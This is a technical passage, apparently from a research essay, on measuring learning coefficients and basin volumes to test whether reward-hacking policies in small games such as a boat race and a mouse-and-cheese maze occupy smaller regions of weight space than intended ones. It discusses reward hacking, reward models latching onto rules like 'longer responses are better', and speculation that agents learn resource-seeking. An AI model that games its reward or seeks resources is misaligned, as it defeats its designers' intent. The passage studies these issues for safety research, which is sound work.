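λ̂ = nβ · (E[G_n(w)] − G_n(w*)).

G_n is the regret estimated from n episodes, β is the inverse temperature, and γ is the localization strength, which keeps the draws near w*. A larger nβ makes draws with lower regret more likely.

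To see why this gives λ, leave out the term with γ. If the volume grows as ε^λ, the amount of it at regret ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1), so the average regret above the minimum is

∫ ε · ε^(λ−1) · e^(−nβε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) · e^(−nβε) dε = λ/(nβ).

Multiplying by nβ leaves λ. Each squared direction contributes 1/2 however steep it is, because the draws spread less far where the surface is steeper.

Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) produces the draws. Starting from w*, it repeats the update

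w ← w − (s/2) · [nβ · ∇G_n(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √s · z,

where s is the step size and z is fresh standard normal noise. One estimate takes these steps:

1. Choose s, nβ and γ, and start a chain at w*.
2. At each update, play a new batch of episodes with the current, disturbed policy and record its regret.
3. Discard the burn-in, the early part of the chain in which regret is still climbing.
4. Average the remaining regrets, subtract the regret at w* and multiply by nβ.
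5. Run several independent chains and compare them.

Elliott and colleagues used five chains of 6,000 updates with 4,800 episodes per update, nβ = 1,000, γ = 200 and a step size of 10⁻⁶. Each policy required 144 million episodes and about five hours on a graphics processor. They used five chains instead of the four usual in supervised learning because the average regret varied more between chains. In a game as small as the boat race, an experimenter can calculate the return and its gradient exactly, which removes most of this noise and computation.

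Lau and colleagues found the step size to be the most important setting. If it is too small, the chain doesn't get far enough from w* and the estimate comes out too low. If it is too large, numerical errors push the estimate up or make the chain diverge. As a check, they calculate the probability that an exact version of the algorithm would accept each step, and recommend an average of 0.9 to 0.95. A lower average means more numerical error, so the steps should be smaller. In their guide they recommend larger steps in that case, which seems to be a mistake. The burn-in is also easy to get wrong. In several experiments they discarded the first 90 percent of each chain, and they warn that even a slow upward slope in the remaining part can indicate a serious underestimate.

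Unlike a classifier's loss, which can rise without limit, a policy's regret can't rise much above that of a policy that acts at random. So if nβ and γ are small and the steps are large, the SGLD chain drifts among policies that are all about equally bad, and their regret provides hardly any information about w*. Elliott and colleagues list two other ways the estimate can fail. With a small γ, a large nβ and small steps, SGLD trains the policy further and finds better weights than w*. With a large γ and a small nβ, the weights barely move, and the change in regret is much smaller than the noise.

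### Why the estimate depends on the scale of the weights

The Gaussian term measures ordinary distance from w*, so it brings back the problem that λ was supposed to avoid. For a direction in which regret rises as (h/2)x², the contribution to λ̂ is

½ · nβh / (nβh + γ)

instead of 1/2. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, a direction with a curvature h of 20 contributes 0.495, one with 0.2 contributes 0.25, and one with 0.002 contributes 0.005. In effect, λ̂ counts the directions whose curvature exceeds roughly γ/(nβ), which is 0.2 here. Rescaling the weights changes the curvatures and can move a direction across that line. If G = 0.01(ab − 1)², λ̂ is about 0.08 at (1, 1) and 0.45 at (10, 0.1), while λ is 0.5 at both.

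When γ is large compared with nβh in every direction, the estimate becomes

λ̂ ≈ nβ/(2γ) × the trace of the Hessian.

If an experimenter sets γ too high, the estimate will measure ordinary sharpness, which Dinh and colleagues showed how to make arbitrarily large.

Lowering γ helps, but then the length of the chain determines how far the weights can move. In the smallest networks on which Lau and colleagues tested the method, the chains took 10,000 steps of size 5 × 10⁻⁷. A weight with no effect on the loss would drift by about 0.07 over such a chain, whereas the Gaussian term, with γ = 1, would have allowed it to drift by about 1. The region the chains explored therefore depended on when they stopped. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the version with the Gaussian term estimates λ under suitable conditions on γ. Their experiments agree with the conjecture.

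They tested the estimate under rescaling in small ReLU networks by multiplying one layer and dividing the next by the same factor. λ̂ stayed the same up to statistical error as the factor varied over eight orders of magnitude, but they had adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match the factor. The test shows that the estimate can be invariant when the experimenter knows how the weights were rescaled, which the experimenter doesn't know when comparing two separately trained policies.

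A workable remedy for ReLU policies is to rescale every network to a standard form and start the chains there. The standard form is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all rescalings of the network's units that leave its behavior unchanged. Networks that differ only by such a rescaling then get the same estimate. This doesn't deal with the wider symmetries of attention layers, and the choice of standard form is still a convention.

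### What the theory assumes about a policy

The proof by Elliott and colleagues that an idealized learner trades regret against λ rests on certain conditions. The point w* must be a local minimum of regret. If it is a global minimum, the main further condition is that no episode that can occur earns more than the optimal expected return from its starting state. (The original statement of this condition contained an error, which the November 2026 version of the paper corrects.)

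The condition that no episode can have negative regret ensures that the noise in the estimated regret vanishes at the optimum, as the proof requires. Suppose the best available action gives a return of 0 or 2 with equal probability. The optimal expected return is 1, but half the episodes return 2 and so have a regret of −1. Even an optimal policy then has an estimated regret that fluctuates around zero. When the condition holds, an average regret of zero means that every episode's regret is zero, so the estimate has no noise.

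Games without random events, such as the boat race, satisfy the condition if the network can represent an optimal policy. The tomato game would violate it once an experimenter lowered the reward for standing in the bucket to match the reward for watering the plants, because an episode in which few plants happened to dry out would return more than the optimal policy's average. Random starting positions don't violate the condition, because the theorem compares each episode's return with the best return from the same starting position.

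If the two policies tie exactly in proxy return, both have zero regret, so both are global minima and the condition covers them. The supervised version of the theory usually also assumes that all optimal weights describe the same behavior. Lapping the track and stepping back and forth on one tile are different behaviors, so they would violate that assumption, but the reinforcement learning version requires only that both policies have zero regret.

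If the exploit earns slightly less than the intended policy, it is at best a local minimum that isn't global. The theorem then requires another condition at that point, which the experimenter would have to verify separately. This condition, called relative finite variance, limits the noise in the difference between nearby policies' regrets to a multiple of that difference. A policy with a slightly lower return, such as finishing the race in CoastRunners, may also not be at a minimum.

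These conditions matter more for predicting which policies learning will favor than for measuring λ. The volume definition uses the exact regret surface, so it needs no assumption about noisy episodes. An experimenter who can calculate returns exactly could still estimate λ in a game with random events, but the theorem would no longer connect that estimate to learning.

### Policies that are never quite optimal

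Most policies choose actions by softmax, which gives every action a positive probability as long as the weights are finite. If the best policy has to choose one action with certainty, no finite weights can represent it. The theory assumes a bounded set of weights that contains an optimal policy. No such set exists for a softmax network in the boat race, where a wrong move from a corner always lowers the return, or in the cheese game that Elliott and colleagues used.

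Suppose again that a policy picks the right action with probability σ(z), so its regret is 1 − σ(z). The regret keeps falling as z grows, so it has no minimum. It stays below ε for all z above roughly log(1/ε), and this region doesn't shrink to a point as ε falls, so there is no exponent to estimate. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 200, the estimator returns about −0.2 at z = 5, because the sampler moves z upward, where regret is lower. At z = 10 it returns about 0. Both policies almost always choose the right action, but the estimates differ because one policy is more confident. In the cheese game, the weights kept growing throughout training.

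Two obvious ways to put the optimum at finite weights create worse problems. A bonus for unpredictable actions also favors mixtures of the exploit and the intended behavior in the boat race. A penalty on the size of the weights typically makes the surface curve in every direction, so λ becomes half the number of weights for every policy.

It seems better to treat λ̂ as a measurement at a finite tolerance. The sampled policies lose λ̂/(nβ) on average, so this ratio roughly measures how far up the sides of the basin the sampler went. The ratio should be well above the small regret that remains because the policy isn't fully confident, and well below the regret of a random policy. If regret is normalized so that a random policy has a regret of 1, a ratio between 0.01 and 0.1 would be reasonable. Setting nβ to 1,000 achieves this for a policy with λ̂ near 30, but for one near 300, nβ would have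 to be closer to 10,000. If no value of nβ meets both requirements, a direct estimate of volume at a stated tolerance is the better measure.

### The cheese game

In the mouse-and-cheese experiment described earlier, the mouse and the cheese were in an 11 × 11 space surrounded by walls. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40 percent of training episodes and could be anywhere in the rest. The mouse earned 1 point for reaching the cheese, discounted by 2 percent for each step of delay. The policy was a convolutional network, and because the game has only 14,520 states, Elliott and colleagues could calculate the policy's regret exactly during training.

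The table repeats the means given earlier and adds the spread of the estimates, which come from several checkpoints in each phase of the 25 runs. The last column is the mean estimate divided by nβ, which gives the average loss of return during sampling.

| Phase | Mean λ̂ | Standard deviation | Loss of return during sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28.42 | 5.65 | 0.03 |
| To the corner, via the cheese if possible | 126.17 | 47.04 | 0.13 |
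| Straight to the cheese | 328.69 | 85.21 | 0.33 |

The estimates differ much more between phases than within them, so the estimator clearly distinguishes these policies. But the maximum reward per episode is 1 point, and a loss of 0.33 is a large part of that. For the third policy, the estimate describes parameters where the loss is well above its minimum, and it may be far from the limit that defines λ. A policy that earns more reward can also lose more before it is as bad as a random one, which could raise its estimate regardless of its complexity.

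Elliott and colleagues tested whether λ̂ is just a linear function of regret. In the 23 runs that went through all three phases, they rejected the hypothesis that the slope of λ̂ against regret was the same between the first two phases as between the last two (p ≈ 0.0001). More convincingly, λ̂ declined gradually during the third phase of every run, while the policy and its regret hardly changed. They interpret this as the network finding simpler ways to represent the same behavior. The norm of the weights rose steadily without the jumps seen in λ̂, so it can't explain them. The estimate therefore depends on more than the return, though differences in return may still account for part of the gap between 126 and 329.

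In an appendix to the paper, the researchers made a comparison closer to the one the hypothesis needs by estimating λ again on a version of the game in which the cheese is always in the corner. Going to the corner and going to the cheese are then both optimal, so the last two phases tie at zero regret. The change from one to the other often still appeared as a spike in λ̂ or a change in its slope. But the estimates varied much more than on the original game, both within runs and between seeds, so the estimator was least reliable in the one published case where two behaviors had equal returns. The researchers suggest that better settings might help.

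If the ranking is right, it counts against the idea that unintended policies occupy small regions. A designer who wanted a cheese-seeking mouse and stopped training in the second phase would get a mouse that heads for the corner, with a λ̂ less than half that of the intended policy. Elliott and colleagues suggest that the same bias toward simple solutions could lead to reward hacking, when a reward model learns a simple rule such as "longer responses are better". They also speculate that agents trained in many environments may learn to seek resources because one general habit is simpler than many tailored strategies. Their experiment doesn't test either suggestion, and it doesn't test exploits that are more complex than the intended task.

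### Networks whose λ is known

The estimator needs testing on cases where λ is known, and mathematicians have worked it out for deep linear networks. Such a network multiplies its input by a series of matrices with no nonlinear step in between. It can therefore compute only what a single matrix could, but its loss surface has many degenerate points like the star above.

Lau and colleagues' estimates closely matched the known values of λ in linear networks with up to 100 million weights. However, those values were the lowest λ among all the optimal weight settings of each network, which is only a lower bound for the particular setting they measured. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, avoided this problem by constructing settings where they could calculate λ exactly. They did this for the most degenerate solutions possible in networks with up to 100 million weights, and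 for more typical solutions in networks with up to about 10,000.

Each of the five samplers tested could get the average error close to zero at some step size, but plain SGLD did so only at step sizes where many of its chains diverged. Two versions that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the optimizers RMSProp and Adam, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. They were also better at ranking networks correctly by λ, which matters most when comparing groups of policies.

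Hitchcock and Hoogland recommend the RMSProp version, partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the steps are too large, its estimates jump to several orders of magnitude above half the number of weights, the highest value λ can take. The Adam version's estimates get worse gradually. When they estimated λ for parts of a small language model, plain SGLD could return plausible but wrong numbers with no sign of an error.

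The errors also depended on the kind of solution. Plain SGLD underestimated λ for the most degenerate solutions but was accurate for typical ones, while the RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it for typical solutions. If policies behave similarly, either pattern could exaggerate a real difference between two groups while leaving their ranking correct, by lowering the estimate for the group with the lower λ or raising it for the group with the higher one.

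No theory explains why the samplers work as well as they do. Proofs that SGLD converges assume that the gradient doesn't grow too quickly far from a solution, and the loss of a linear network with two or more layers breaks that assumption. Deep linear networks are also an incomplete model of other networks, because their λ is always half the number of independent directions that lead away from the set of solutions. In general λ can be lower, as with G = a⁴, where one direction leads away and λ is 1/4.

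An experimenter could turn the benchmark, which has no rewards, into a reinforcement learning task. The agent would receive a random list of numbers x, and its action would be the list that the linear network computes from x. Its reward would be minus the squared distance between that action and Bx, where B is a fixed matrix. Its regret would then equal the benchmark's loss, so λ is known. Running the full reinforcement learning code on this task would catch mistakes in the sampler and the settings, but it wouldn't test the problem with softmax.

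For ordinary networks, there is only indirect evidence that λ̂ can be trusted. Lau and colleagues trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and momentum values. Most reached a training loss near zero, but those with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower λ̂ and better test accuracy. In 80 runs on handwritten digits, an optimizer designed to find large regions of low loss reached solutions with lower λ̂ than SGD did, as expected. These results suggest that λ̂ measures something real, but they also show that training settings alone can shift it, even when the loss is the same.

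### Checks before comparing policies

An experimenter who wants to compare λ̂ between exploit and intended policies should do the following:

- **Share the settings.** Use one step size, nβ, γ, chain length and burn-in for every policy. Choose them on pilot policies of both kinds, which then stay out of the comparison. Tuning each group separately could create a difference or hide one.
- **Vary nβ.** λ̂ should stay roughly level while nβ changes by a factor of ten. If it grows in proportion to nβ, either the sampled policies have become about as bad as random ones, or the Gaussian term is holding the weights so tightly that nβ no longer affects where they go.
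- **Vary the step size, γ and the chain length.** Halving or doubling each one shouldn't change which group has the higher average. If lowering γ keeps raising λ̂, the estimate still depends on the scale of the weights.
- **Rescale the weights.** Apply random rescalings that leave the policy's behavior unchanged, as in the check for sharpness measures, and confirm that λ̂ stays the same after conversion to the standard form.
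- **Count the negative estimates.** A negative λ̂ usually means that the sampler found lower regret than at w*, so w* wasn't a minimum. Training the policy further is a better response than raising γ until the number turns positive. Lau and colleagues removed rare negative and diverging estimates by hand, but here that could bias the result if one group produced more of them. Report the number in each group.
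- **Check the rank order.** Estimate every policy twice, with different step sizes or different samplers, and count how many pairs keep the same order. With 20 exploits and 20 intended policies, there are 400 pairs with one of each. If only slightly more than half of them keep their order, the estimates are mostly noise, however small the error bars on each one look.

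## What does a direct estimate of basin volume add?

A region's volume at a given tolerance ε is V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ, so it depends on the constant c as well as the exponent λ. Steeper curvature makes c smaller but leaves λ unchanged.

Suppose an exploit has a λ of 30 and a c of 10⁻²⁰, and an intended policy has a λ of 40 and a c of 1:

| Tolerance ε | Exploit: 10⁻²⁰ · ε³⁰ | Intended: ε⁴⁰ |
|---|---|---|
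| 0.1 | 10⁻⁵⁰ | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁰ |
| 0.001 | 10⁻¹¹⁰ | 10⁻¹²⁰ |

The exploit's region is smaller than the intended policy's at a tolerance of 0.1 but larger at 0.001. A constant of 10⁻²⁰ is plausible. A λ of 30 can come from 60 curved directions, and multiplying the curvature in each by 4.6 shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10²⁰.

Real training stops at a finite tolerance, so c can still matter. The rule that an idealized learner minimizes n·G + λ·log n leaves c out because the influence of c fades as the number of episodes n grows. With c included, the learner in this example favors the intended policy up to about 3,500 episodes and the exploit after that. Such swaps also seem to occur in real networks. When Fan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate two interleaved spirals of points (the "swiss roll"), changing the loss threshold could change which solution appeared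 larger.

### Measuring a basin with random directions

Huang and colleagues estimated the volumes of their classifiers' basins by measuring how far each basin extends in random directions. For a policy with n weights, the procedure is:

1. Choose a tolerance ε above the policy's own regret.
2. Draw n standard normal numbers and divide them by their joint length, which gives a random direction u.
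3. Move away from w* along u until regret reaches ε, and record the distance r(u). A binary search finds it quickly, but if regret can fall again after rising, small outward steps are safer.
4. Repeat for many directions, average r(u)ⁿ, and multiply by ωₙ, as in the volume formula given earlier.

Huang and colleagues used 3,000 directions. Fan and colleagues used 500, and a single measurement took them 50,000 passes over the data. Such a measurement takes little compute in a game as small as the boat race, where an experimenter can calculate returns exactly.

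The method covers only the part of the basin that straight lines from w* can reach without leaving the basin, which Scherlis and Belrose call a star domain. It excludes regions around a bend, for example.

Because each radius is raised to the power n, the longest one practically determines the average over 3,000 directions. Even with only the 15,684 policy weights in the boat-race networks of Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, a radius 1 percent longer than another adds about 10⁶⁸ times as much to the sum.

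The longest of the 3,000 distances is also usually far too short. Suppose a basin is an ellipsoid with a radius of 1 along half its axes and 10 along the other half. Its volume equals that of a ball with a radius of √10, or about 3.16. But a random direction has a component along every axis, and the short axes limit the distance to the edge to about 1.41. With 15,684 weights, a typical estimate of the volume is too small by a factor of about 10⁵⁵⁰⁰. The estimator is still unbiased, meaning that its average over endless repetitions would be correct, but that average depends on directions so rare that no experiment would ever draw one.

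Scherlis and Belrose point out that the error is almost always an underestimate. By Markov's inequality, the chance of overestimating the volume by m orders of magnitude is at most 10⁻ᵐ, so the estimate is in effect a lower bound. However, comparing two lower bounds doesn't tell us which volume is larger. A round basin with a radius of 3 is smaller than the ellipsoid above, but its estimated volume would be thousands of orders of magnitude larger. If exploits' basins were more uneven in shape than those of intended policies, they would look smaller for that reason alone.

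On a quadratic surface, the radius in a typical direction is about

r ≈ √(2εn / Trace(H)),

where H is the Hessian. Ranking policies by this estimate is then nearly the same as ranking them by the ordinary Hessian trace, which rescaling the weights can change at will.

Rescaling can also change the exact volume. Fan and colleagues show that it doesn't in a model that multiplies two weights, and leave open whether this holds more generally. In a ReLU network, multiplying the p weights that enter a unit by α and dividing the q weights that leave it by α multiplies the volume by α^(p−q), which is 1 only when p equals q. A first-layer unit in the boat-race network has 176 incoming weights, counting its bias, and 64 outgoing ones. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones multiplies the volume by 2¹¹², or about 5 × 10³³, without changing the policy. Fan and colleagues reduce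 this problem by scaling each random step to the size of the weights in the same layer or filter. They found the same overall trends without this correction, but with more variation.

### Searching the flat directions

Scherlis and Belrose improve the estimate by drawing flat directions more often and correcting for having done so. They multiply each random direction u by a matrix P with determinant 1, called a preconditioner, to get v = Pu. They then measure the radius r along v and average

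(r / ‖v‖)ⁿ

instead of rⁿ. This amounts to measuring the basin in stretched coordinates in which its volume is unchanged. In the ellipsoid above, the best P shrinks the short axes by √10 and stretches the long ones by √10. The basin becomes a ball in the new coordinates, and every direction gives the exact volume.

For a quadratic surface, the ideal preconditioner P is proportional to H^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. A large network's Hessian is too big to compute, so Scherlis and Belrose approximate its diagonal, for example with the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer already stores. Because the estimates are practically lower bounds, the preconditioner that gives the largest estimate is the most accurate. In a digit classifier with 4,810 weights, preconditioners based on the diagonal gave much larger estimates than the method without preconditioning, but the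 full Hessian of the behavioral measure hardly helped. Scherlis and Belrose found the full Hessian's poor performance surprising and suggest it may be a form of overfitting.

A preconditioner could also bias the comparison, for example by fitting the basins of intended policies better than those of exploits, so Scherlis and Belrose also report the estimate without one. For policies, computing the preconditioner's diagonal from the regret surface would be better than reusing Adam's averages, because those come from the training objective, which often includes a value-function loss and a bonus for unpredictable actions.

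Ordinary volume can also be infinite, either because of rescaling or because some weights have no effect. In the digit classifier, some pixels were never used in the test images, so the weights attached to them could take any value. The boat race network has 175 inputs, one for each possible content of each of the 25 cells. Because the walls and arrows never move, only 33 of these inputs are ever on, so 9,088 of the 15,684 weights have no effect on the policy.

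Scherlis and Belrose measure volume under the Gaussian distribution of initial weights, so the local volume is the chance that a freshly initialized network falls inside the region.

The Gaussian measure, however, penalizes large weights. If two regions have the same shape, but the squared length of the weights in one is larger by 100 times the initial variance, the region with larger weights is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable. A policy whose weights grew during a longer training run could therefore seem to occupy a smaller region. Converting every ReLU network to the standard form described for the λ estimate removes differences in weight size due to rescaling, but not those due to real growth.

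### Results for trained networks

Scherlis and Belrose mostly measured the volume in which a network's behavior, rather than its loss, stays nearly the same. They measured changes in behavior by KL divergence, which is zero when two networks assign the same probabilities to every output and grows as those probabilities move apart. For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimated the chance of randomly drawing a network within 0.01 nats (the unit of KL divergence) of it at one in 10^360,000,000. This number illustrates the scale, and they say it's unclear how accurate their estimates are.

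They also compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights, one of them "poisoned" so that it performed badly on new images. By the end of training, the poisoned network had the smaller local volume, with or without preconditioning. Early in training it had the larger one, and the order reversed at around step 30,000, so a comparison at an early checkpoint would have led to the opposite conclusion. In the estimate without preconditioning, one unusually long direction accounted for almost the entire result for the clean network.

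As the tolerance ε varied from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² nats, both networks' volumes changed roughly as ε^(n/2), as they would on a surface that curves in every direction. If that exponent is right, λ is the same for both networks and they differ only in c. However, this is weak evidence about λ, because the estimator would tend to produce this exponent whether or not it is correct. On any quadratic surface, the radius in a random direction grows as √ε, even if many of the axes are flat.

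An independent check on volume is possible with the random sampler that estimates λ. Scherlis and Belrose suggest running it at a series of temperatures and combining the results, a method called thermodynamic integration. For a policy with zero regret at w*, let λ̂(t) be the estimate when nβ, the weight on regret, equals t. Then

log Z(T) = −∫₀ᵀ λ̂(t)/t dt,

where Z(T) is a soft version of volume, in which weights count less as their regret rises. If λ̂ stays at 30 while t goes from 100 to 1,000, Z shrinks by a factor of 10³⁰. The sampler must keep the same Gaussian weighting at every temperature. This takes much longer than measuring radii, but a small game could afford it for a few policies of each kind, to see whether both methods rank them in the same order.

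### Small basins, bad and good

Huang and colleagues created their bad solutions by adding a second term to the loss:

(1 − b) × the usual loss on the training data + b × the average of −log(1 − p) on the poison data.

In this formula, p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer, and b is the share of poison examples in each batch. The second term rewards wrong answers on examples outside the training set. On photographs of house numbers, the poisoned and ordinary networks both classified every training image correctly, but on new images the poisoned network was 28.2 percent accurate and the ordinary one 97.1 percent. Both networks had the same architecture, initial weights and settings, except for b. On the ordinary loss surface, the good basins had at least 10^10,000 times the volume of the bad ones.

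A small difference in radius could produce this difference in volume. If the network had 269,722 weights, like the version of the same architecture that Huang and colleagues used on another dataset, a difference of about 9 percent in radius would be enough.

Fan and colleagues repeated the poisoning on two other image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found smaller basins even when the mislabeled examples amounted to only about 3 percent of the original data. Correctly labeled examples also shrank the basins in the digit experiment described earlier, so the poisoning results alone don't show that bad solutions are small. On the loss surface of just 60 digits, networks trained on only those 60 had the largest basins but classified only about 67 percent of new digits correctly. Networks trained on all 60,000 had smaller basins and classified about 98 percent correctly. The averages come from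 ten seeds, and the trend was the same at a tenth of the original loss threshold.

The pattern had exceptions in the swiss roll and modular arithmetic tasks. Once the dataset was large enough, ordinary training sometimes found solutions with smaller basins than those of networks trained on more data. These differences were about as large as the differences between random seeds. In modular arithmetic, training for 5,000 epochs instead of 500 barely changed the training loss, but it sharply raised accuracy on new problems and shrank the basins.

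In both the poisoning and the dataset-size experiments, the networks with smaller basins also had to fit examples outside the measured loss. A similar difference in training could bias a reward-hacking experiment in either direction. If the intended policies were trained on the true reward and the hacking policies on the proxy, the intended policies' basins might look smaller on the proxy surface because those policies had to meet an extra requirement. If the hacking policies were instead fine-tuned on examples of hacking, their basins might look smaller. Both kinds of policy should therefore come from the same training on the same proxy.

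The boat race allows a direct measurement of this effect. Suppose some runs learn to complete laps in the open game because of their random starting positions, while others learn to do so in a version with the loophole closed. Both groups behave the same way but were trained on different rewards, so any difference between their volumes on the open game's surface comes from the training objective, not from reward hacking. The extra lapping policies from the closed game should therefore be kept in a separate group.

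### Where one basin ends and another begins

The null-space walk in the boat race and the argument from tied policies showed that exploit and intended policies can share one basin, and a shared basin has only one volume. *Connected Superlevel Set in (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2023) proves more generally that, in a game whose full state the agent can see, the policies above any given return form a connected set, even when their returns differ.

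Their proof constructs the path explicitly. Let μ₁(s) and μ₂(s) be the fractions of time that two policies spend in state s. For each α between 0 and 1, define the policy

π_α(a|s) = [α·μ₁(s)·π₁(a|s) + (1 − α)·μ₂(s)·π₂(a|s)] / [α·μ₁(s) + (1 − α)·μ₂(s)].

The frequency with which this policy visits each state and takes each action there is a weighted average of the two original policies' frequencies. Since return depends only on those frequencies, the policy's return is the same weighted average of the two original returns, so it never falls below the lower one. An exploit with a slightly lower return than the intended policy is therefore connected to it at any return threshold that both meet.

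The theorem assumes that every policy can eventually reach every state and doesn't visit them in a fixed cycle. Zeng and colleagues extend it from tables of action probabilities to the weights of some networks. The networks must have activations such as leaky ReLU, a first layer with at least twice as many units as the game has states, and progressively narrower layers after that. The boat-race network's first layer is wide enough for the game's eight positions, but the network uses ordinary ReLU and has two layers of equal width, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. Zeng and colleagues also don't settle what happens when the agent can't see the full state. In the game with two keys and two doors, the low-regret set does split.

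An experimenter who can't rely on separate basins can still compare the neighborhoods of individual policies, but has to decide which changes to the weights leave a neighborhood:

| A changed policy stays in the neighborhood of w* if | What could mislead |
|---|---|
| its regret is below ε | The neighborhood of a lapping policy may include exploits |
| its KL divergence from the original policy is below ε | Harmless changes in behavior count as leaving |
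| its regret is below ε and it keeps the same label | The label thresholds affect the size |

Scherlis and Belrose prefer neighborhoods based on KL divergence. These are more compact, and the divergence is always zero at w*, so the policy doesn't have to be exactly at a minimum. These neighborhoods also distinguish boat-race behaviors that have the same regret. If a policy's probability of going forward from arrow tiles drops from 0.99 to 0.5, its regret stays the same, but the average divergence over the track is about 0.32 nats, far above a tolerance of 0.01.

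KL volume measures how much a network's parameters can vary while it keeps one exact behavior, but the hypothesis concerns how much they can vary while it keeps its proxy return. An exploit that pads its answers with arbitrary text could have a large region of low regret and a small KL volume, because each kind of padding is a different behavior.

The estimate also depends on which states the divergence is averaged over. When every episode starts in the same corner, the exploit visits two tiles and the lapping policy visits eight. If each policy's divergence is averaged over the tiles it visits, fewer of the exploit's moves have to stay the same, so its region will probably look larger. If the average covers all eight tiles for both policies, the exploit's arbitrary moves on tiles it never reaches also have to stay the same. Random starting positions avoid the problem because both policies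 then have to choose a move on every tile.

A neighborhood defined by both regret and label seems to fit the hypothesis best. In the boat race, the experimenter would move outward from w* until either regret reached ε or the expected true return left the range for that label. The ranges should be equally wide, such as below 10 for exploits and above 90 for laps. If everything up to 50 counted as an exploit, the exploit regions would measure larger simply because of the labeling.

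### Testing for a barrier

Calling two regions separate basins requires evidence of a barrier between them. The usual test moves along a straight line from one set of weights to the other and measures the height of the barrier as

max over t of [G(t·w₁ + (1 − t)·w₂) − t·G(w₁) − (1 − t)·G(w₂)],

with t between 0 and 1.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) applied this test to language models trained on the same data with different seeds. One task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some models relied on word overlap between the two sentences, a shortcut that works on ordinary examples but fails on pairs such as "the dog scared the cat" and "the cat scared the dog". Others relied more on sentence structure. Straight lines between models with different strategies tended to cross barriers, while models with the same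 strategy were mostly connected.

The shortcut studied by Juneja and colleagues is a useful analogue of reward hacking because it arose in ordinary training. They found that a model's sharpness was a poor predictor of its strategy, and that its cluster of connected models was a much better one. This is some evidence against shortcuts being generally sharper. However, the two clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary examples, so the comparison wasn't at equal loss.

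A barrier on the straight line doesn't rule out a way around it. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, trained one image classifier on pictures with a small box whose position gave away the answer, and another on pictures without the box. The first relied on the box and the second ignored it. Straight lines between them crossed a barrier, even after the researchers reordered the hidden units of one network to match the other. But they easily found curved paths with no barrier, of the form

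w(t) = (1 − t)²·w₁ + 2t(1 − t)·w₁₂ + t²·w₂,

by training the middle point w₁₂ to keep the loss low along the path.

For exploit and intended policies, a reasonable test would be:

1. Convert both networks to the standard form and reorder the hidden units of one to match the other. Neither step changes what the policies do.
2. Calculate regret at closely spaced points on the straight line. If it stays below the threshold throughout, the policies share a basin at that threshold.
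3. If it doesn't, train a curved path like the one Lubana and colleagues used.
4. If that fails too, use the mixtures π_α as a guide. Train a network to imitate one mixture after another, starting each time from the previous weights, and check regret on the short lines between successive networks.
5. If every attempt fails, report the lowest barrier found. A failed search doesn't prove that there is no path. Proof requires an argument like the one for the keys and doors.

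The experimenter should run the same test on pairs of exploits and pairs of intended policies. If the barrier between two lapping policies from different seeds is as high as the barrier between a lapping policy and an exploit, the second barrier has more to do with the seeds than with reward hacking.

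## What must be held equal between the two policies?

An exploit policy can have a lower λ or a larger volume than an intended policy simply because it gets a higher proxy return, trained for longer or was scored on different data. Proxy return is the first thing to match, because theory lets us convert a difference in return into an equivalent difference in λ.

### The trade-off between regret and complexity

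Elliott and colleagues consider a learner that, after n episodes, gives each setting of the weights a probability proportional to exp(−n·G(w)), multiplied by its prior probability. Weights whose regret exceeds a region's minimum G by much more than 1/n get almost no probability. By the definition of λ, the rest of the region has a volume of roughly (1/n)^λ. The region's total probability is therefore roughly proportional to

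e^(−nG) · n^(−λ).

Minus the logarithm of this quantity, called the free energy, is the expression introduced earlier:

F ≈ n·G + λ·log n.

The learner favors the region with the lower F. The first term of F penalizes regret and the second penalizes complexity.

With n = 10,000, log n is about 9.2. A regret gap of 0.01 adds 100 to F, the same as a λ difference of about 11 (100/9.2). Suppose the policy with the higher regret has a λ lower by 5. The lower λ reduces its F by only 46, so its F is still 54 higher, and the learner favors the other policy by about e⁵⁴, or 3 × 10²³, to 1.

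If the experimenter wants regret to count for at most a tenth as much as a difference Δλ, the regret gap δG must satisfy

δG ≤ 0.1 · Δλ · log n / n.

For Δλ = 10 and n = 10,000, the limit is about 0.0009, and it gets stricter as training gets longer. In the cheese game, Elliott and colleagues trained each policy on 8,138 batches from 9,600 parallel copies of the game. If each copy contributes one episode per batch, n is about 78 million, and a regret gap of 0.00005 points would cancel the entire difference of about 200 in estimated λ between the last two phases.

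But these numbers don't apply directly to a trained network. Nobody knows which n corresponds to a given run of SGD, and the theory also allows regret to be multiplied by an arbitrary constant. The choice of n and of this constant is irrelevant only if the two policies have exactly equal regret.

Unequal regret also distorts the measurements themselves, and here the size of the error is easier to calculate:

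- The estimate of λ subtracts the regret at w*. If training stopped slightly above the bottom of the basin, the estimate falls by about nβ times the excess. With nβ = 1,000, an excess of 0.001 lowers it by 1.
- If the basin includes everything with regret below 0.05, a policy with a regret of 0.001 starts slightly closer to the edge. With λ = 30, its volume shrinks by a factor of (0.049/0.05)³⁰, or about 0.55. A regret of 0.01 would make it about 800 times smaller.

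For small games, a regret tolerance of 0.001 seems reasonable, on a scale where a random policy has a regret of 1. The volume comparison needs a tighter tolerance if λ is in the hundreds.

### Three ways to match returns

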